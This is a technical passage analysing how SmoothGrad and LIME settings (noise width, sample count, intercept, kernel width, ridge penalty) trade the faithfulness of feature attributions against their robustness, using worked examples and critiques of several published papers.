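For x³, the noise adds 3δ² to every score, which leaves R unchanged. In the running example, δ = 1 changes the scores from 3, 12 and 27 to 6, 15 and 30. R stays at 1764 and F rises from 0 to 27. With δ = 2, the shift is 12 and F is 432. The constant 14 does better, with an F of 294 and perfect robustness. On the grid from −5 to 5, SmoothGrad becomes less faithful than the best constant at a noise width of about 2.7. For any polynomial of degree three, including one with products of different features, the noise shifts each feature's scores by a constant and leaves R unchanged.

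For eˣ, the noise multiplies every score, and so every difference between scores, by e^(δ²/2), which is more than 1 for any δ above zero. At δ = 1 the factor is about 1.65, so R is 2.7 times as large as for the raw gradient, and SmoothGrad is also less faithful. If the user cares only about F and R, no δ above zero makes sense for this function.

For the sine, SmoothGrad gives the expected trade-off. The noise multiplies every score by c = e^(−δ²/2), so R is multiplied by c² while F rises. The result is close to the frontier but not on it, because the noise shrinks the mean score as well as the deviations from it, whereas on the frontier the mean stays at ḡ. On the grid from −5 to 5, SmoothGrad's F is about 8 percent above the lowest F possible at the same R. This excess would vanish if the mean gradient over the inputs were zero, as it is over a whole number of periods.

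So SmoothGrad fails the two-part test from the previous section in a different way for each function. It shifts the mean of the scores for x³, exaggerates the deviations for eˣ, and shrinks the mean for sin x.

A rule for small δ covers all of these cases. Write g″ for the second derivative of the gradient, or, with several features, the sum of its second derivatives along each feature. To a first approximation SmoothGrad adds (δ²/2) · g″ to the score, so that F is about (δ⁴/4) · Σₙ ‖g″ₙ‖² and R changes by about

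2Nδ² · Σₙ (gₙ − ḡ) · (g″ₙ − ḡ″)

where ḡ″ is the mean of g″ over the inputs. R falls when the gradient bends downward where it is high and upward where it is low, as at the peaks and troughs of a wave. It rises when the gradient bends upward most where it is highest, as for eˣ. The function sin(e^(x/10)) is a less obvious case of the same kind. Its gradient is lowest at the upper end of the grid and also bends downward most sharply there, so the noise pushes the lowest scores lower still.

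The gradient of x²/10 + sin 3x is a slow drift, x/5, with a fast wave on top. Wide noise removes the wave and leaves the drift, as the last row of the table shows. On the grid, that end point has an F about 74 percent above the frontier's at the same R, so SmoothGrad looks poor when F and R use equal weights. Many users would still prefer it to the frontier's answer, which keeps part of the wave to match the gradient more closely. The drift gives very similar scores to neighbouring inputs and different scores to distant ones, so SmoothGrad would score much better on this function if R used local weights.

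### What the number of samples adds

With a finite number of samples, SmoothGrad's scores also contain sampling error. For x³, the variance of one score is (36x²δ² + 18δ⁴)/n. With δ = 1 and n = 50, the errors at inputs 1, 2 and 3 raise the expected F from 27 to about 38 and the expected R from 1764 to about 1809. Too few samples therefore worsen both faithfulness and robustness. This variance falls in proportion to 1/n, but taking more samples doesn't reduce the 27 that comes from the blur.

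Reusing the same random draws for every input improves R, because the errors partly cancel when one attribution is subtracted from another. In the example, the expected R is then only about 1773. F does not improve, since it compares each score with its own gradient.

Smilkov and colleagues found little change in their heatmaps beyond 50 samples, but they judged the images by eye, and ranking features may need more samples. Tadesse and colleagues compared which feature ranked highest under different settings for a cubic function. SmoothGrad with δ = 1 and SmoothGrad with almost no noise had an agreement score of only 0.68, where 1 is full agreement. The exact formula adds the same amount to every feature, so it cannot change their order. Sampling error is the most likely explanation, though it is odd that R still looked flat in the main comparison despite errors of that size.

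### Can smoothing improve both properties?

Yeh and colleagues argue that it can, and support the claim with two theorems and an experiment. The theorems apply to any attribution Φ averaged over nearby inputs z, with weights k(x, z) that add up to one. SmoothGrad is the case where Φ is the gradient and the weights are Gaussian.

The first theorem concerns max-sensitivity and states that

max-sensitivity of the smoothed attribution at x ≤ average max-sensitivity of Φ around x

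The right-hand side of the inequality is the average sensitivity over the neighbourhood of x, so smoothing can increase the sensitivity at x if the raw gradient is steadier there than nearby. For example, the raw gradient of |x| at x = 3 has a max-sensitivity of zero within a distance of 1. This rises to about 0.04 after smoothing with δ = 1, which spreads the effect of the kink at zero as far as 3. The theorem limits the smoothed sensitivity to the neighbourhood average, but does not guarantee an improvement at x. For eˣ, the two sides are equal, and smoothing increases the sensitivity at every input.

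The second theorem makes a similar statement about infidelity:

infidelity of the smoothed attribution at x ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) · average infidelity of Φ around x

C₂ measures how much the prediction errors of neighbouring attributions cancel when averaged. It is at most 1, and is small when some neighbours predict too much and others too little. C₁ is how much the model's response to the perturbation varies across the neighbourhood, divided by how badly the neighbours' attributions predict the response at x. It is small when the model is much steadier than its attributions.

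The theorem guarantees that smoothing gives lower infidelity than the neighbourhood average only when the fraction in front is below 1, which means C₂ < 1 − 2√C₁. If C₂ is 0.5, for example, C₁ must be below 1/16. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, but the fraction is negative when C₁ is above 1/4. Infidelity can't be negative, so the usable condition is C₁ < 1/4. They add that the average infidelity around x is usually very close to the infidelity at x, which is plausible for narrow smoothing but is not part of the proof.

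They illustrate the favourable case with a function of two features, a and b, whose gradient flips between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow diagonal bands. At a = 20 and b = 11.9 the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b is irrelevant, even though raising b to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives scores close to (0.5, 0.5) everywhere. These scores correctly predict the rise of 2 and hardly change from one input to the next.

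### The experiment on images

Yeh and colleagues smoothed three kinds of attribution on 50 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: the gradient, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass. They used 200 samples with uniform instead of Gaussian noise, within 0.2 of each pixel's value. They measured max-sensitivity within a distance of 0.1 per pixel.

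Each cell in the table gives max-sensitivity, then infidelity, and lower is better for both. The local attributions are the scores themselves, and the global ones are the scores multiplied by the image. For the global attributions, they measured infidelity by removing square patches, as in their test of adversarial training. For the local ones, they replaced the image with a noisy blank, and "Noisy baseline" is the attribution they optimised for that perturbation.

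| Attribution | MNIST, local | MNIST, global | CIFAR-10, global | ImageNet, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.86 / 4.12 | 0.56 / 2.38 | 1.15 / 15.99 | 1.16 / 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.23 / 1.84 | 0.28 / 1.89 | 1.15 / 13.94 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 / 2.75 | 0.47 / 1.88 | 1.08 / 16.03 | 0.93 / 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.22 / 1.52 | 0.26 / 1.72 | 0.90 / 15.90 | 0.48 / 0.23 |
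| Guided backpropagation | 0.85 / 4.13 | 0.58 / 2.38 | 1.18 / 15.99 | 1.09 / 0.15 |
| Guided backpropagation, smoothed | 0.23 / 1.84 | 0.29 / 1.88 | 1.15 / 13.93 | 0.41 / 0.15 |
| Square | – | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.99 / 2.27 | 1.33 / 0.04 |
| Noisy baseline | 0.35 / 0.51 | – | – | – |
| SHAP | – | 0.35 / 1.20 | 0.93 / 5.78 | – |

Smoothing improved the result in 22 of the table's 24 comparisons and tied in the other two. The ties were the gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and guided backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet, so Yeh and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that smoothing improved both measures for every method and dataset. The improvements also varied widely in size. Smoothing cut the local gradient's infidelity on MNIST by more than half, but it changed infidelity on ImageNet by at most 0.01, and the table has no margins of error.

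On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered the gradient's infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94, while Square, an optimised attribution, reached 2.27. Smoothing therefore removed only a small part of the avoidable error there, and most of the rest had some other cause.

As the smoothing radius increased from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling. Infidelity fell at first and then rose, so beyond a certain radius the user has to accept higher infidelity to get lower sensitivity.

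### How far do the definitions explain the disagreement?

Tan and Tian (2023) take the opposing view in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*. They argue that for any model, an explanation method may become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and they prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. They tested their theory on six explanation methods and four network architectures. According to Tadesse and colleagues, Tan and Tian's faithfulness metric is equivalent to gradient matching when the perturbation is Gaussian and similarity is measured by Euclidean distance.

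Smoothing that changes the raw gradient always reduces faithfulness as measured by gradient matching, but not necessarily as measured by infidelity. People who disagree about whether smoothing made an attribution less faithful can therefore both be right. For the model |x| at x = 0.5, for example, the raw gradient is 1, but SmoothGrad with δ = 1 gives a score of about 0.38, because some of the noisy inputs fall below zero, where the gradient is −1.

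| Measure at x = 0.5 | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the gradient | 0 | 0.38 |
| Infidelity, perturbation of +1 or −1 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Max-sensitivity, r = 1 | 2 | 0.77 |

Smoothing has improved both faithfulness and robustness if faithfulness is measured by infidelity, but it has traded faithfulness for robustness if F is the measure. Infidelity measures a score's error in predicting what happens if x moves by a whole unit. The lowest infidelity that any score can reach here is 0.25, and SmoothGrad has come close to it.

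The cubic also reproduces the fall and rise in infidelity that Yeh and colleagues saw on MNIST. With a perturbation of +1 or −1, SmoothGrad's infidelity for x³ at x = 2 is 36 + (3δ² − 1)². As δ increases from 0, infidelity falls from 37 to a minimum of 36 at δ ≈ 0.58, then rises, passing 37 again at δ ≈ 0.82. At δ ≈ 0.58 the scores for the three inputs are 4, 13 and 28, the best scores found earlier for this perturbation. F rises throughout. The best noise width depends on the size of the change the user has in mind, and is zero for an infinitesimal change.

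Faithfulness explains only part of the disagreement, because the two sides also measure robustness differently. Yeh and colleagues rescaled every attribution to length 1 before measuring sensitivity. That removes any effect of smoothing on the overall size of the scores, so neither the damage that noise does to a sum of exponentials nor the gain for a sum of sines would show up.

Rescaling can also create a gain in robustness where R shows none. For example, let f = x₁³ + x₂³, with inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1). The gradients are (3, 12) and (12, 3), and SmoothGrad with δ = 1 changes them to (6, 15) and (15, 6). The distance between the two attributions is 12.7 both before and after smoothing. But smoothing makes the attributions longer, so once they are rescaled to length 1, the distance falls from 1.03 to 0.79. A user who looks only at the relative brightness of pixels would call that an improvement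 in robustness, but one who reads the scores as rates of change would not.

The choice of test functions matters too. If a model's output never changes by more than L per unit of distance, SmoothGrad's attribution never changes by more than L/δ per unit. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove this kind of bound for noise in a network's weights, and the same argument works for noise in the input. A ReLU network has a finite L because it consists of finitely many linear pieces. The functions x³ and eˣ get steeper without limit, and Gaussian noise can reach arbitrarily far out, so they have no finite L. Wider noise therefore guarantees some local robustness for a ReLU network but not for x³ and eˣ, two of the formulas on which SmoothGrad did worst. The guarantee only limits change per unit of distance, though, and R with equal weights mostly compares inputs that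 are far apart.

The bound also qualifies Tan and Tian's claim that blurring a model with a kernel gives strictly more robust explanations. The claim cannot hold for every model and every measure, since x³ and eˣ are counterexamples, so it must depend on conditions that exclude such cases.

### Robust explanations for free?

Tan and Tian also prove that the robustness of explanations depends on the robustness of the model, and conclude that a robust model automatically provides robust explanations. In a simple version of this idea, if the output never changes by more than L per unit of distance, then no gradient is longer than L and no two gradients differ by more than 2L. A small L therefore limits how much the explanation can change in absolute terms, but not relative to the gradient's size. The earlier example sin(1000x)/1000 has L = 1, and its gradient still ranges from −1 to 1.

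Yeh and colleagues' figures for an adversarially trained MNIST network fit the claim. Its raw gradient had a max-sensitivity of 0.21, lower than that of the ordinary network's smoothed gradient, which is 0.28 in the table above and 1.82 elsewhere in the paper. Smoothing had little left to improve in the adversarially trained network's gradient. It lowered max-sensitivity further, to 0.13, and barely changed infidelity, from 0.36 to 0.35. "Free" here doesn't count the accuracy lost in making the model robust.

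Another check on faithfulness is to scramble the model and see whether the attribution changes, as it should if it depends on the model. Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of an image network and correlated the attributions from before and after, so a lower correlation is better. Smoothing lowered the gradient's correlation from 0.17 to 0.10, but when they ignored the signs of the scores, as many heatmaps do, smoothing raised it slightly, from 0.57 to 0.62.

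### Stability when the training changes

Ye and Farnia study a different kind of stability. They keep the input fixed and ask how much the attribution changes when the same kind of network is trained again on a slightly different dataset. This matters to a scientist who uses an attribution to learn, for example, which region of a retinal image relates to anaemia. If a second network trained on similar data highlights another region, the first heatmap was partly due to chance in training.

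Their stability error compares training sets that differ in a single example. For the raw gradient, they derive an upper bound that shrinks as the training set grows and increases with the number of training steps. For SmoothGrad they multiply that bound by

(A/δ)^(1/(βc + 1))

where A depends on the network's weights, β limits how fast the gradient of the training loss can change, and c sets the size of the training steps. The bound goes to zero as δ grows. Ye and Farnia summarise this as an improvement by a factor of 1/δ, which is accurate only if βc is close to zero. With βc = 1, doubling the noise width lowers the bound by about 30 percent instead of half. They also describe the factor as smaller than 1, which requires δ to be larger than A.

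They define fidelity error as the largest expected distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps, so it is a worst-case measure related to F. Their bound for it is Λδ√m, where Λ again depends on the weights and m is the number of features. The √m appears because a Gaussian noise vector with m entries has a typical length of δ√m. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √m is about 388, so even when the noise looks faint in each pixel, SmoothGrad averages over images that are far from the original in total distance.

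As δ increases, one bound falls and the other rises. This suggests a trade-off but does not prove one, because an upper bound can rise while the quantity it limits stays the same. For x², for example, SmoothGrad equals the raw gradient at every noise width, so the fidelity error is always zero. Ye and Farnia therefore also tested the idea on image datasets. In one illustration, they trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared the maps for the same test picture. The smoothed maps agreed better with each other and differed more from the unsmoothed ones. These results support a trade-off for real networks, but they concern stability across training runs, which R does not measure. An attribution could be identical across runs and still change sharply between neighbouring inputs.

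### Speckle and spatial frequency

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, start from what a viewer sees. A speckled heatmap varies rapidly from pixel to pixel, so it contains high spatial frequencies. They measure the complexity of an attribution by its *expected frequency*:

EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω

where S(ω) is the strength of frequency ω in the map. They treat SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred stand-in for the model, and measure unfaithfulness as the gap between the expected frequency of the original model's map and that of the stand-in's map.

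For a fixed model, these definitions make a trade-off arithmetically necessary. If the raw gradient has an EF of 10 and SmoothGrad lowers it to 6, the gap is 4 because complexity fell by 4. The gap also excludes some errors that F includes. Shifting the highlighted region to another part of the image can leave the strength of every frequency unchanged. Adding the same amount to every score, as SmoothGrad does for a sum of cubes, changes only frequency zero, which has no weight in EF.

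Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their activation function, replacing ReLU with versions whose corner at zero was rounded to different degrees. Across ten random seeds on each of four image sets, rounder activations on average lowered the expected frequency of the raw gradient. With less speckle to remove, a user needs less smoothing and the gap is smaller. They support this with a theorem that links sharp changes in the network's function to high spatial frequencies in its gradient, for data such as images in which neighbouring features are strongly correlated.

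Tadesse and colleagues, by contrast, report that on images SmoothGrad improves robustness but not smoothness, the similarity of neighbouring pixels' scores within one map. Their evidence about smoothness is a visual comparison for two images. SmoothGrad averages each pixel's score across noisy copies of the image, not across neighbouring pixels, so its design doesn't guarantee a smoother map. But if the theorem of Mehrpanah and colleagues applies, blurring the function should also reduce the speckle, as it does in their example. The size of the reduction probably depends on the network.

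### Choosing the width

The usual advice, from Smilkov and colleagues, is a δ of 10 to 20 percent of the range between the smallest and largest input values. They chose these percentages by looking at heatmaps from one ImageNet network, because they considered quantitative evaluation of such maps an unsolved problem. They also noted that the ideal level varies by image.

On the grid from −5 to 5, the rule gives a δ between 1 and 2. For the sine, this reduces R to between 2 and 37 percent of its value for the raw gradient. For the exponential, it multiplies R by between 2.7 and 55. A rule based only on the range of the inputs gives the same δ for both functions, so the user would have to compute the attributions at a few noise widths and check whether R falls.

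*AdaptGrad* (2024) raises another problem with the rule, which is that Gaussian noise pushes some samples outside the range of valid inputs. The network was not trained on such inputs, and its gradients there add further noise to the map. The problem is worst for pixels at the edge of the range, such as black pixels, which fall below the valid minimum in about half of the samples. *AdaptGrad* estimates the share of this extra noise at up to 12.6 percent and proposes adapting the sampling to the input.

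Part of SmoothGrad's distance from the frontier also comes from samples outside the range. Suppose the samples for x³ had to stay between −5 and 5, and the user widened the noise until they were spread evenly over that interval. Every input would then get a score of 25, the mean gradient over the interval, which would put SmoothGrad at the robust end of the frontier. Unrestricted Gaussian noise never reaches that point, because widening it brings in steeper slopes from outside the interval.

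For F and R with equal weights, noise follows the frontier exactly if it keeps the input unchanged with probability a and otherwise replaces it with one of the N inputs chosen at random. The expected gradient is then a·gₙ + (1 − a)·ḡ, which is the formula for the frontier. In the running example, a = 1/2 gives scores of 8.5, 13 and 20.5, the halfway attribution from the earlier table. But half of a loan applicant's explanation would then come from the model's behaviour on randomly chosen other applicants, most of whom may have nothing in common with the person asking.

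## What do LIME's noise width and sample count do?

SmoothGrad needs the model's gradients. The owner of a commercial credit-scoring model might not share them, and the gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere. LIME needs only the model's outputs. It explains a single loan decision based on numerical features in four steps.

1. It samples many artificial applicants. The usual version for tables draws them from a normal distribution fitted to the training data, as Visani, Bagli and Chesani describe in *OptiLIME* (2020). Other versions draw them from around the applicant.
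2. It runs the model on each of them.
3. It gives each sample a weight that falls with distance from the applicant, such as exp(−‖a − x‖²/kw), where x is the applicant, a is the sample and kw is the *kernel width*.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted outputs by least squares, often with a penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients are the scores.

The kernel width kw sets the size of the region that the linear model has to fit. In versions without weights, the noise width δ sets it instead. The number of samples determines how close the scores come to those that unlimited samples would give, and the random seed determines which samples LIME draws. The penalty shrinks every score towards zero.

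### With an intercept, LIME matches SmoothGrad

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied a version of LIME called C-LIME. It draws samples from a Gaussian distribution centred on the input and leaves out LIME's weights, since most samples already lie close to the input. It then fits a linear model with an intercept (a constant term). They proved that with unlimited samples and the same δ, C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same attribution.

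For one feature, the slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, turns that covariance into an average gradient:

cov(a, f(a)) = δ² · E[f′(a)]

The lemma comes from integration by parts. The derivative of the Gaussian density p(a) is −(a − x)·p(a)/δ². Moving the derivative from f to p therefore turns the average of f′(a) into the average of f(a)(a − x)/δ², which is the covariance of f(a) and a divided by the variance of a. For x³ at x = 2 with δ = 1, the means of a, a³ and a⁴ are 2, 14 and 43, so the slope is 43 − 2 × 14 = 15, the same as SmoothGrad's score.

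All the closed-form results for SmoothGrad therefore also hold for C-LIME. Widening the noise shifts the scores for x³ without changing R, and worsens both losses for eˣ.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but it fails for functions with jumps. If a model outputs 0 below zero and 1 above it, its gradient is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad gives a score of 0 at every input and noise width. C-LIME at x = 0 gives about 0.40/δ, which correctly shows that the output rises with x. The equivalence covers ordinary neural networks but not decision trees, which are one of the main reasons to use LIME.

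### A bound on how fast the scores can change

Agarwal and colleagues also prove a robustness bound. If the model's gradient is never longer than G, then with unlimited samples each method's attribution changes by at most G/(2δ) per unit of distance between inputs.

The constant in this bound is slightly too small. For f(x) = |x|, G is 1, so the bound is 0.5/δ, but SmoothGrad's score changes at a rate of about 0.80/δ at x = 0. A lemma in the proof omits a factor of 2. Restoring it gives G/δ, the form of the bound in the previous section. The smallest constant that works for every model is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The corrected bound is still proportional to 1/δ.

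This doesn't contradict the result for x³, because x³ has no largest gradient. If we continue the curve as straight lines below −5 and above 5, the largest gradient G is 75 and the bound is about 60/δ. But the raw gradient of this function never changes by more than 30 per unit, so the bound adds information only when δ exceeds 2. The guarantee can improve with δ while the attribution hardly changes, or even gets worse, over the widths that people use.

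### Leaving out the intercept

The LIME formula that Tadesse and colleagues give has no intercept, so the fitted line has to pass through the origin. This changes what LIME converges to. The results in this part are derived here from that formula, assuming unlimited samples.

For one feature, the best line through the origin has slope E[a·f(a)]/E[a²]. As δ shrinks, the samples gather at x and the slope tends to f(x)/x instead of the gradient. In the running example, the scores tend to 1, 4 and 9, which are the function-matching scores from the earlier table. The next table compares the two versions as the noise widens.

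| δ | With intercept | F | R | Without intercept | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 3, 12, 27 | 0 | 1764 | 1, 4, 9 | 392 | 196 |
| 1 | 6, 15, 30 | 27 | 1764 | 5, 8.6, 13.8 | 190 | 235 |
| 1.5 | 9.8, 18.8, 33.8 | 137 | 1764 | 9.1, 13.6, 19.4 | 99 | 315 |
| 2 | 15, 24, 39 | 432 | 1764 | 14.6, 20, 26.5 | 199 | 429 |

Without an intercept, widening the noise from zero initially makes the attribution more faithful and less robust, the opposite of what is usually expected. At δ = 1.5, F is 99, which is within 1 percent of the lowest possible value at that R, and the attribution dominates the version with an intercept at the same width. This is a coincidence, because the errors from the missing intercept lower the scores, the blur raises them, and the two effects nearly cancel at this width.

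The accident disappears if we measure the feature from a different zero point. Suppose we add 10 to every input and adjust the model to compute (u − 10)³ at u = 11, 12 and 13. The model behaves the same and the gradients are still 3, 12 and 27, but with narrow noise the scores without an intercept drop to 0.09, 0.67 and 2.08. Without an intercept, a loan applicant's explanation would depend on whether the bank records year of birth or age. Fitting an intercept removes this dependence on the choice of zero.

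With several features, the version without an intercept gives

w = s + x · (f_δ(x) − s · x) / (‖x‖² + δ²)

where s is SmoothGrad's attribution and f_δ is the blurred model. For narrow noise, this is the attribution closest to the gradient among all those with no function-matching loss. The correction can change which feature ranks first. For a sum of three cubes at the input (5, 4, −4), the gradient is (75, 48, 48), so the first feature leads. The scores without an intercept are about (53, 30, 66), and the third feature leads.

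### What did the comparison find for LIME?

Regression software often adds an intercept by default, so we can't tell from the printed formula whether Tadesse and colleagues used one. Two of their results suggest opposite answers.

In the comparison of top-ranked features for a cubic function, LIME and SmoothGrad have an agreement score of only 0.75 at a noise width of 0.00001. If LIME has an intercept, both should reproduce the gradient almost exactly at that width and so agree nearly always. A missing intercept would explain the disagreement, but a penalty on the coefficients or some other departure from C-LIME might too. At widths of 1, 2 and 3, the agreement is 0.69, 0.76 and 0.79, but sampling error could account for much of the disagreement at these widths.

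The other result comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Directly Optimizing Explanations for Desired Properties* (2024). It describes both SmoothGrad and LIME as faithful but not robust for the sum of cubes, whatever the noise width. LIME with an intercept does behave this way when the noise is narrow. Without an intercept, narrow noise in the running example gives a higher F than the constant 14 does, which is too high to call LIME faithful.

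LIME, like SmoothGrad, moved along a fixed path as δ varied, and the path often lay off the frontier. For the sum of sin(eˣ), both methods stayed on the same trend even under large changes in δ. Redefining faithfulness as function matching made both methods more suboptimal for the cubic and changed the direction of the trend for the sine. δ gives the user poor control over the balance between faithfulness and robustness, and for the cubic this holds with or without an intercept. It remains uncertain exactly where LIME's dots should lie, so comparisons of LIME with SHAP on these plots are uncertain too.

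### Bias from the width, noise from the samples

As with SmoothGrad, taking more samples reduces the sampling error but not the error from the width. For the same number of samples, LIME's sampling error is larger than SmoothGrad's because LIME estimates the slope from the model's outputs, and the model's curvature disturbs the fit, whereas SmoothGrad computes the slope directly at each sample. For x³, the variance of one C-LIME score is approximately (90x²δ² + 42δ⁴)/n, about 2.4 times SmoothGrad's. The table separates the two errors for the running example, using this approximation with n = 50 and fresh samples for each input.

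| δ | F from the width | F added by sampling | R with unlimited samples | R added by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 1764 | 26 |
| 1 | 27 | 28 | 1764 | 111 |
| 2 | 432 | 141 | 1764 | 564 |

With 50 samples, wider noise therefore makes C-LIME less robust on the cubic, even though its expected R does not change. Taking 5000 samples would divide the values in the sampling columns by 100 and leave the other columns unchanged.

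Experiments by Agarwal and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained small neural networks on three datasets: 1000 simulated points with 2 features, 10,503 Polish companies with 15 features (to predict bankruptcy), and 12,330 online shopping sessions with 11 features (to predict a purchase). With δ = 1, the average distance between the SmoothGrad and C-LIME attributions became small on all three datasets by about 100 samples, far fewer than their theory requires.

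The robustness test used 10 close neighbours of each test input, generated with a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature, and recorded the largest change in the attribution. For both SmoothGrad and C-LIME, this change approached zero as the number of samples grew. SmoothGrad levelled off at about 200 samples, sooner than C-LIME and at a lower value. The neighbours are so close to the input, compared with δ, that the sample clouds nearly coincide and the expected attributions can hardly differ. Most of the change measured at low sample counts was therefore probably sampling noise.

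The bound on the expected attribution, meaning the one that unlimited samples would give, gets worse as δ shrinks. On the bankruptcy data, however, both methods became robust with fewer samples when δ² was 0.01 or 0.1 than when it was 1, because the model curves less within a narrower neighbourhood and so disturbs the estimate less. These results are compatible because the bound doesn't cover how many samples are needed to approach the expected attribution. Convergence was also slower for a version of the bankruptcy model whose training was stopped early, at 86 percent accuracy instead of 96.

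The paper's theoretical sample count for C-LIME grows with the number of features and depends on how far the input lies from the origin. That distance should not matter when the fit has an intercept. It enters because this part of the proof uses the least-squares formula without an intercept, although the main theorem includes one. At x = 2 with δ = 1, the formula without an intercept converges to 8.6, whereas the equivalence with SmoothGrad requires 15.

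### Seeds and settings

Agarwal and colleagues cite several studies that predate these theorems, including 2018 work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, showing that very small changes to the input can drastically change LIME and SHAP explanations. When such an experiment draws new samples for every input, sampling noise adds to any real difference between the explanations. Only repeating the experiment with more samples, or with the same random draws, can separate the noise from the real difference.

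In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) kept the input fixed and changed the settings of seven attribution methods. They used 1735 ImageNet photographs that four image classifiers, two ordinary and two adversarially trained, all labelled correctly. LIME for images hides random patches of the picture, so it has no δ, but it has a patch layout, a sample count and a seed. For a picture of a lit match, rerunning LIME with its default settings and a different seed produced a visibly different heatmap.

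Sample count also mattered for SmoothGrad. Bansal and colleagues compared its heatmaps at 50 samples, the usual default, with those at 800. The pixel-by-pixel difference was more than five times as large for an ordinary network as for its adversarially trained counterpart. The heatmaps could look stable while the scores kept changing, which is another reason to doubt that 50 samples are enough.

Across methods, some settings caused up to ten times as much variation in the accuracy of explanations as others. Accuracy was measured by whether a heatmap located the main object and by how the classification changed when the highest-scoring pixels were removed or inserted. Averages over the whole dataset hid much of this sensitivity, as would happen if a new setting improved some explanations and worsened others by similar amounts. A benchmark average is therefore poor evidence that any one explanation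 is reliable. These results are from 2020 and cover image classifiers of that time, and the share of the variation due to LIME's seed alone is not clear from the headline figures.

### Where the samples come from matters

C-LIME and the version that Tadesse and colleagues tested both shift their samples with the input. The usual version for tabular data draws samples from the same training distribution for every applicant, and only the weights depend on the applicant. As the kernel width grows, the weights become equal, and every applicant gets the same linear model. With unlimited samples, this version is therefore guaranteed to reach R = 0 for any model if the kernel is wide enough, whereas SmoothGrad has no such guarantee.

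In the running example, suppose LIME samples from a normal distribution with the three inputs' mean of 2 and variance of 2/3. A Gaussian density multiplied by a Gaussian kernel is another Gaussian, so Stein's lemma still applies, but the weighted samples are now centred at a point between the input and the mean. With an intercept, no penalty and unlimited samples, the scores are as follows.

| Kernel width kw | Scores | F | R | Lowest possible F at that R |
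|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4.7, 12.4, 23.9 | 12.6 | 1121 | 12.1 |
| 4/3 | 7.8, 13, 19.8 | 76.1 | 434 | 74.6 |
| 4 | 10.7, 13.5, 16.7 | 167.7 | 108 | 166.4 |
| unlimited | 14, 14, 14 | 294 | 0 | 294 |

Here the kernel width gives users the control they hope for from a hyperparameter. Widening the kernel moves the attributions from the raw gradient to the best constant, and they stay close to the frontier throughout. This is only one cubic with three inputs, and for other models the curve may lie further from the frontier. But the example does show that LIME's poor control in the published comparison is partly due to the version tested. A wide kernel has the same drawback as SmoothGrad with replaced inputs, because an applicant's explanation then depends mostly on how the model treats other people.

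The penalty on large coefficients can undo this good behaviour. According to a formula in the appendix of Agarwal and colleagues, a ridge penalty (proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients) multiplies C-LIME's scores by δ²/(δ² + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty relative to the average squared error. With λ = 1, the penalty halves the scores at δ = 1 and reduces them to about 1 percent of their unpenalized values at δ = 0.1. A narrow neighbourhood then produces scores near zero, which look very robust but explain nothing. Visani and colleagues found the same distortion in LIME's default settings. They recommend removing the penalty because it is normally used to handle noisy data, and a model's outputs contain no noise.

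### Tuning the kernel width

*OptiLIME* is a method for choosing the kernel width automatically. Visani and colleagues measured adherence and stability. *Adherence* is the weighted R² of the linear fit, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the fit explains (this R² is unrelated to the robustness loss R). *Stability* is how often repeated runs on the same input give statistically equal coefficients.

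*OptiLIME* first examines a model of one feature, a fifth-degree polynomial fitted to 20 points from the curve x·sin(x) + 10. As the kernel widened, adherence fell and stability rose for every point in the dataset. To use this pattern, the method lets the user set the adherence they require, such as 0.9, then searches for the widest kernel that still achieves it, which should also be the most stable.

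They then applied it to a boosted-tree model that predicts the risk of death over twenty years from 79 features, using clinical data from 14,407 people. They explained the model's predictions for two randomly chosen people at a target adherence of 0.9, which took about two minutes per person on a laptop. The model appeared more nonlinear around one of them, whose explanation needed a narrower kernel and had less stable scores. One more year of age added 3.56 to the predicted risk score for the 65-year-old and 0.79 for the 49-year-old. Some of this difference may come from the tuning rather than the model, because the two explanations used different kernel widths.

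*OptiLIME* balances adherence against the computation needed for more samples, which is a different trade-off from the one between F and R. Stability here compares runs on the same input, and with enough samples it would be perfect at any kernel width. R compares different inputs and does not vanish with more computation.

Stability also depends on where the samples come from. A narrow kernel gives almost no weight to most samples from the training distribution. If it keeps the equivalent of half the samples for each of 10 independent features, it keeps about one in a thousand overall. For a smooth model with D features, a rough calculation gives a score variance proportional to width^(2 − D), so narrowing the kernel increases the noise when there are more than two features. When the samples surround the input, as in C-LIME, narrowing the neighbourhood reduces the noise. This difference in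 sampling probably explains most of the disagreement between Visani and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues, who report opposite effects of a narrow neighbourhood on stability. It does not explain the one-feature example, where the rough calculation predicts less noise from a narrower kernel. The index used by Visani and colleagues may behave differently because it tests whether scores are statistically equal, not how much they change.

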